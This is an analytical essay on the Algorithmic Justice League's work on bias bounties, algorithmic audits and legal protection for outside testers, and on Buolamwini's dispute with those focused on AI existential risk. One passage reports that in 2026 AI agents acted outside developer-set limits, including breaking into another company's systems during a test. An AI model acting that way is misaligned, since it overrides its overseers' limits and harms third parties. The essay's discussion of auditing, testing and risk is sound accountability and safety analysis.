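AJL's page on CRASH gives the example of a tenant locked out of their home by face recognition software that performs poorly on Black faces. Suppose the software's maker runs a well-funded bounty program like those for security bugs, and the tenant sends in a complaint.

It may fall outside the program's scope, because the fault is a false negative and nobody has broken in. A security team might even regard a door that stays shut as the safe outcome. The landlord, who chose the system and could hand out keys, isn't part of the program.

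Bias is even harder to prove. Every face recognition system rejects some genuine users, so one lockout doesn't show bias. Suppose the door wrongly rejects 1% of attempts by lighter-skinned tenants and 3% of attempts by darker-skinned tenants. An 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance would require about 770 attempts from each group, made by many different people. A tenant can't run a test that large, although the company could.

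The tenant's report would also rate low on severity, because a security rating depends on what an attacker could gain, which here is nothing. It would score higher under Twitter's rubric, which was based on harm to people, but would still lose points if only one building seemed to be affected. The rule about duplicates works badly too, because the tenant earns nothing if a neighbor reported the same fault last month, even though repeated complaints are what would make bias worth investigating.

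Even after a successful report, the company may take months to pay the tenant and retrain its software, and the tenant needs to get in tonight. They may also want compensation for the harm, or want the landlord to remove the system, and a bounty provides neither. If the bounty's terms forbid publication, tenants in other buildings won't hear about the fault.

CRASH was meant to route each complaint to someone who could act on it, such as a lawyer, a journalist, a community organizer or a technologist. That is clearly better for this tenant, because a lawyer could deal with the landlord while a technologist ran the test, and a bounty might help pay for the test.

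### Who audits, and who pays the auditor

An algorithmic audit is a structured examination of a system for errors, bias or harm, and it can begin without a complaint. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) classifies audits by who does them. A company's own staff carry out first-party audits, its contractors carry out second-party audits, and people with no contract with the company carry out third-party audits, such as *Gender Shades*.

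They listed 438 people at 189 organizations involved in auditing, interviewed ten leading figures and received 152 survey responses. Only 56 respondents had ever taken part in an audit. The survey found:

- 95% of respondents wanted the law to require audits, though they split over whether to cover all systems (42%) or only high-stakes ones (53%).
- 82% wanted mandatory disclosure of at least some results. But of 43 auditors asked to link to their own process, seven linked to any documentation and four to results.
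- 80% of auditors had recommended changes that the system's owner did not make.
- 19 of 46 auditors called it critical to involve the people most at risk. Two supplied evidence of having done so.

The 95% figure may overstate support for such a law, since auditors would gain business from it and AJL drew its sample from people already committed to the field. Most respondents were in the United States. The figures on secrecy and ignored advice are more persuasive, because auditors have little reason to exaggerate them.

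Costanza-Chock and colleagues recommend mandatory independent audits, notice to people when an algorithm makes decisions about them, and a standard way to report harm. They also suggest considering accreditation for auditors, although 75 respondents ranked it last among their priorities. Accreditation could keep out careless auditors, but also journalists and community groups.

AJL's founder, Joy Buolamwini, had by then been involved in an audit that raised the question of independence. In 2021 the cosmetics brand Olay hired ORCAA, Cathy O'Neil's auditing firm, to examine Skin Advisor, a tool that recommends products from a selfie. Olay's *03 Steps to #DecodeTheBias* describes ORCAA as AJL's "audit partner" and credits Buolamwini with "providing expertise throughout the process". ORCAA found the tool less accurate for the youngest and oldest users and slightly less accurate for people with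 darker skin. Olay said it had begun adding more varied faces to its data.

Buolamwini was also Olay's partner in the advertising campaign that publicized all this. "I really commend Olay for holding up the mirror," she told Browley (2021), in *Olay Teams Up with Data Scientist to Help Tackle Racial Bias*. Olay was supporting a cause she cared about by paying for 1,000 girls to attend a coding camp.

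By AJL's later definitions, this was a second-party audit, and a fairly open one. Olay offered the public the full report, whose findings were not flattering, whereas the hiring-software company HireVue put its own ORCAA audit behind a nondisclosure agreement. But Olay chose both the auditor and the product, which was low-stakes. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) warns that this kind of selection and payment can compromise auditors. Finding out whether the partnership softened anything would require a second auditor with no ties to Olay, Buolamwini or AJL.

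### Bounties and outside testing since 2022

The research firm Forrester predicted that at least five large companies would introduce bias bounties in 2022, according to Built In's *Should Your Company Put a Bounty on Biased Algorithms?* When Kucenko and colleagues searched in November 2024, they found five bias bounty programs of any kind, all run by American organizations. Twitter was still the only company to have held one on its own AI tool.

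Organizers of Twitter's contest founded the nonprofit Bias Buccaneers. Its 2022 contest offered $16,000 for building a model that labels faces by skin tone, gender and age, which is not really a search for harm. The group hoped to hold at least two more contests in 2023, but Kucenko and colleagues found no sign of them and could not open its website.

In 2024 the Department of Defense offered $24,000 to people who could find bias in a chatbot. The winner, Keith Hoodlet, found that the chatbot discriminated against pregnant women and tended to assume that senior officers were men. Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit led by Chowdhury, planned ten contests and had announced three, on subjects from chatbot errors to tree planting in India. Bugcrowd sells private bias tests, which invited researchers carry out.

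These five programs fall short of AJL's recommendations. Four were open to the public, and the Pentagon's required no coding, but most winners had technical backgrounds. Only Twitter and Bias Buccaneers clearly let entrants publish their findings. All five were contests with deadlines, which suit people looking for a project better than people who have just lost their benefits. Anthropic and OpenAI have also adopted bug bounties, but a company can pay for reports of security flaws without inviting complaints of unfair treatment.

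Outside testers still lack secure legal protection. A journalist who audits algorithms told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that the main barrier was "probably legal". The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US anti-hacking law, could make it a crime to collect data in ways that break a website's terms. A federal court ruled in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) that research into algorithmic discrimination does not violate the act, but the journalist said the threat "constantly hangs as a specter over the work we do".

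*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes standard flaw reports for general-purpose AI, disclosure programs that cover many kinds of flaw and protect researchers from legal action, and a shared system for sending reports to everyone a flaw affects. AJL asked for similar measures in 2022. A company's promise not to sue would help researchers, but it would not bind prosecutors or other companies.

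CRASH does not appear to have produced a working reporting system. In August 2026, six years after the grant for a platform, AJL's page on the project still described what CRASH "will explore" and "will prototype". The tenant in AJL's example could sign up for the project there, but could not file a complaint.

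## Present harms and existential risk: Buolamwini's position and the replies

AJL's third dispute is about how much attention should go to harms AI does now, such as face recognition software locking tenants out of their homes, and how much to the fear that AI could someday wipe out humanity.

In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) objected that the statement drew attention away from demonstrable risks such as propaganda and bias. Buolamwini made the same complaint at greater length in *Unmasking AI*, which Random House published that October. The book presents her own views. In TIME's *Joy Buolamwini*, she said AJL's purpose is to "prevent AI harms and increase accountability", which doesn't rule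 out work on catastrophes.

### Unmasking AI

The book is mostly a memoir, with poems. Buolamwini describes how she came to study bias, helped the Brooklyn tenants who appear in *Coded Bias*, and joined a discussion of AI with President Biden. Her main claim is that better data alone won't fix the coded gaze.

Collecting better data can even do harm. Publishers Weekly's review of *Unmasking AI* (2023) mentions Buolamwini's example of a Chinese startup that gathered photos of Zimbabweans' faces to fill a gap in its data. She calls this "data colonialism" because foreign companies profit from the faces.

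Reviewers mostly liked *Unmasking AI*. Publishers Weekly put Buolamwini among the sharpest critics of AI. *An Autobiographical Journey Through AI* (Lohr, 2024), a statistician's review, approved of her warning that data collected because it is easy to get reflects the standpoint of whoever collected it. Kirkus Reviews found the content inspiring but the prose "not always" so. An advance reader on NetGalley who had followed her work for years couldn't tell who the book was for and thought specialists would learn little from it.

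### The excoded and slow harm

Buolamwini calls anyone harmed by an AI system "excoded". In *‘Unmasking AI’ and the Fight for Algorithmic Justice*, she gives Syed the example of Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police arrested when she was eight months pregnant, after face recognition software misidentified her. Woodruff had contractions in a holding cell. Less visible cases include a clinical algorithm ruling out a transplant or a screening program discarding a résumé. Buolamwini also counts people whose professions are in danger, and the actor Tom Hanks, whose AI-generated double advertised a service he had not endorsed.

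Buolamwini says that AI systems "can kill us slowly", and she borrows the term "structural violence" from the Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung to describe these less visible cases. It means harm that institutions do by keeping people from what they need, without direct physical violence. For example, a tenant-screening program might reject a family repeatedly until they settle somewhere with dirtier air and no decent food shop. Their health could suffer and they could die earlier, but their death certificates would not mention the software.

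This is a good answer to anyone who thinks AI can threaten lives only if it becomes superintelligent, but it is harder to use as a measure of harm. Saying that the program shortened those lives requires knowing what a human letting agent would have decided, and letting agents discriminate too. A word that covers both a wrongful arrest and a fake advertisement featuring a film star is also little help in deciding which to deal with first.

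### Her argument

The fullest version is an excerpt from the book that MIT Technology Review ran in October 2023. Buolamwini (2023), in *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*, argues as follows:

1. AI systems already do serious harm, such as false arrests and wrong diagnoses.
2. Superintelligent agents that threaten humanity are hypothetical.
3. People who say the hypothetical harm matters more shift money and lawmakers' attention away from the harm that exists.
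4. Companies that claim to fear a catastrophe could prove it by not releasing the tools they say might cause one.

Buolamwini rejects the story in which AI becomes an agent in its own right and destroys us, but she does worry about deadly AI. She wants governments to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots has long urged such a ban. Four-legged robots with guns "haunt my sleep", she told Syed. When IEEE Spectrum (2024) asked about superintelligence, she answered that the x-risk that concerned her was "the x-risk of being excoded", then talked about weapons and slow deaths from lack of health care, housing and work.

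She is also wary of the people who tell that story. In *Unmasking AI*, a favorable student review of her book, Nguyen reports that the book criticizes effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has taken up existential risk as a cause. Center for Humane Technology's *No One is Immune to AI Harms with Dr. Joy Buolamwini* (2023) summarizes an interview in which she challenged technology leaders who promote "alignment", the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Applied to alignment, her idea of the coded gaze raises the question of whose goals the makers have in mind.

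### Does a danger have to be demonstrated?

Buolamwini writes that existing systems are more dangerous than hypothetical "sentient" ones "because they are real". But being real does not by itself make a system more dangerous, because the size of a danger depends on how likely it is and how bad it would be. Sentience also matters little, since a machine that feels nothing could do enormous damage by competently pursuing the wrong goal.

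In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people may ignore it. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail, and managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophe, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

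Price suggests that the acceptable risk from AI should be no higher than the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight, about 1 in 10 million. Even that chance of killing eight billion people means 800 expected deaths. The estimates people give are far higher. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey of machine learning researchers in which the median respondent saw a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction.

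One objection is that this reasoning could forbid almost anything, because anyone can imagine a big enough disaster. Price accepts this for tiny probabilities but replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. A critic could still say that figures such as the 5% are guesses, whereas the *Challenger* engineers knew the part they were worried about. Price concedes that the engineers' expertise was unusually clear-cut but says risk managers often have to work with rough expert judgments.

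Price's rule gives governments a reason to investigate the risk, but no reason to spend more on it than on preventing wrongful arrests.

AJL itself relies on a version of the rule. Its case against airport face scans is partly about what the cameras could become, and Buolamwini has said that the system is "just one line of code" from mass surveillance. That is also a prediction. If it justifies action now, then calling a danger from more capable AI "hypothetical" can't be enough to dismiss it.

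Some AI behavior that was hypothetical when Buolamwini wrote has since occurred. In 2026, AI agents acted outside the limits their developers had set, in one case breaking into another company's systems during a test. These incidents were far less serious than extinction, but they allow people to study loss of control in real cases.

Her challenge to the companies is a fair test of their sincerity. It is weaker as evidence about the risk, because a company may believe in a danger and still release its product for profit, or for fear that a rival will do so first. Some worried scientists, such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley, work at universities. Many people who fear superintelligence agree with her that companies should hold back. More than 700 people signed a Future of Life Institute statement calling for a ban on developing it, according to CyberScoop.

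### Does one worry crowd out the other?

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings about extinction from AI make people care less about its present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the US and Britain. Depending on their group, participants read five headlines with opening lines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in one newspaper's style to keep the tone consistent.

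Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were and how much they would matter. The table shows the effect of the catastrophic headlines on ratings of present harms. The p-values are adjusted for the large number of hypotheses in the study, and a value below 0.05 conventionally counts as significant.

| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
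|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven estimates are positive, the opposite of what distraction would produce, though only one is significant. The one negative estimate, for impact in the second experiment, just misses significance, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. The third experiment's unadjusted p-value implies a margin of error from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a large drop looks unlikely. Participants in every group thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

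This is good evidence against the simplest form of the distraction argument, but it measures only what people think just after reading five headlines. Years of news coverage might have a different effect. Rating scales also let people mark every risk as serious, whereas a newspaper editor or a senator has to choose among them. Hoes was careful to say, in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes too far in treating the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

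Warnings of extinction may not hold enough public attention to distract much from present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such warnings have failed to mobilize the public for long, and that concern about AI rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health instead.

### Money and lawmakers' time

Buolamwini's complaint was about resources and legislation, which the experiments did not measure. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, makes the same distinction and treats the effect on institutions as an open question. Campaigners had raised that question in March 2024, when groups including the ACLU and Fight for the Future wrote to the US commerce secretary. Data & Society's *Ensuring AI Safety Begins with Addressing Algorithmic Harms Now* (2024) says they wanted the government's new AI Safety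 Institute to pay attention to well-known harms. It does not name AJL among the signers.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into causal steps and finds several of them doubtful. For instance, talk of extinction may have drawn investment into AI, but ChatGPT could have caused both. The paper does accept that technology executives can distract from present harms when they resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves.

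The argument that work on existential risk diverts money from present harms holds only if a donor or agency would otherwise have paid for work on those harms. Effective altruists who fund research on superintelligence probably wouldn't have given the same money to a campaign about face recognition. Diversion is more plausible at a government institute with a fixed budget, because its staff can't work on everything.

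Buolamwini's requests offer a rough test for legislation. In 2023 she told TIME that Congress should pass the moratorium on federal face recognition and that the government should implement its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, including its protections against algorithmic discrimination. She praised the European Union's AI Act for restricting live face recognition in public, although the final law has exceptions for the police. She also told Syed that the US needed laws that went beyond companies' voluntary commitments, and that most discussions of AI policy left out redress for people already harmed. AJL was by then collecting people's stories through a reporting site, though this was not a form of redress.

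Congress has not passed the moratorium. Buolamwini had welcomed Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which covered discrimination and safety, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. States have since passed laws on the most advanced AI models. California's SB 53 (2025) requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. The California law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Structural violence falls outside that definition, however many people it kills, because it harms them slowly and individually rather than in a single incident.

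Rules against discrimination have fared worse. In May 2025 Congress was considering a bill that included a ten-year pause on state regulation of AI. Buolamwini opposed the pause because campaigners had won most of their protections from states and cities. The Senate removed it from the bill that July. In December Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, in which he criticized a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. The NAACP objected that the order limited the states without setting any enforceable federal civil rights standards, according to the Lawyers' Committee's *Leading Civil Rights Organizations Respond to Executive Order*.

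Lawmakers have made more headway on catastrophes than on discrimination, as Buolamwini feared, but this doesn't show that attention to catastrophes held back work on discrimination. Trump objected to what the Colorado law required, and would presumably have done so even if nobody had mentioned superintelligence. The ten-year pause would have threatened state laws of both kinds. A better argument that attention was diverted would be that narrow laws on advanced models let legislators feel they have dealt with AI. To show that, someone would have to find legislators who dropped a discrimination bill after passing a safety one.

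Buolamwini commented on the pause in a live interview for the podcast Design Matters, which WBUR Festival's *Design Matters* (2025) dates to May 30, 2025. The episode came out on July 14, after the Senate vote, and PRINT Magazine's *Design Matters* (2026) republished it in July 2026, so her comments can seem more recent than they are. She also warned against replacing government workers with AI, citing an eating disorder charity that replaced its helpline staff with a chatbot, then had to shut the chatbot down because it gave harmful advice. The interview did not cover superintelligence.

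### People in both camps

The two camps overlap more than one might expect from their dispute. In 2023 Buolamwini signed a statement from FAccT, the main academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing. The statement called for policy based on existing research into the harms of AI "of all levels of complexity and capability". Gebru, Raji and Costanza-Chock also signed, as did several researchers known for their work on catastrophic risk, including David Krueger, Andrew Critch, Roman Yampolskiy and Haydn Belfield of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The statement lists AJL only as Buolamwini's affiliation, so her signature doesn't commit the organization. It also doesn't rank the harms, which made it easy for people in both camps to sign.

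The measures both sides support are more substantial. AJL wants independent audits, published results and a way for people to get redress. People worried about catastrophe also want outsiders to test AI systems, companies to disclose what they find, and developers to be legally liable for damage. Legal protection for outside testers would help someone looking for bias in a hiring tool as much as someone checking whether a model can plan a cyberattack. The tests would differ, though, and a regulator could easily fund one kind and neglect the other.

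Some researchers go further and treat present harms as part of existential risk. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) describes how AI well short of superintelligence could worsen other threats to humanity. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, another signer of the FAccT statement, distinguishes a single decisive catastrophe from an accumulation of smaller harms that leaves society too weak to recover from a shock. Such an accumulation resembles structural violence on the scale of a civilization. The argument is more convincing for surveillance and disinformation, which can damage a country's ability to govern itself, than for biased loan decisions, which are wrong whether or not they make collapse more likely.
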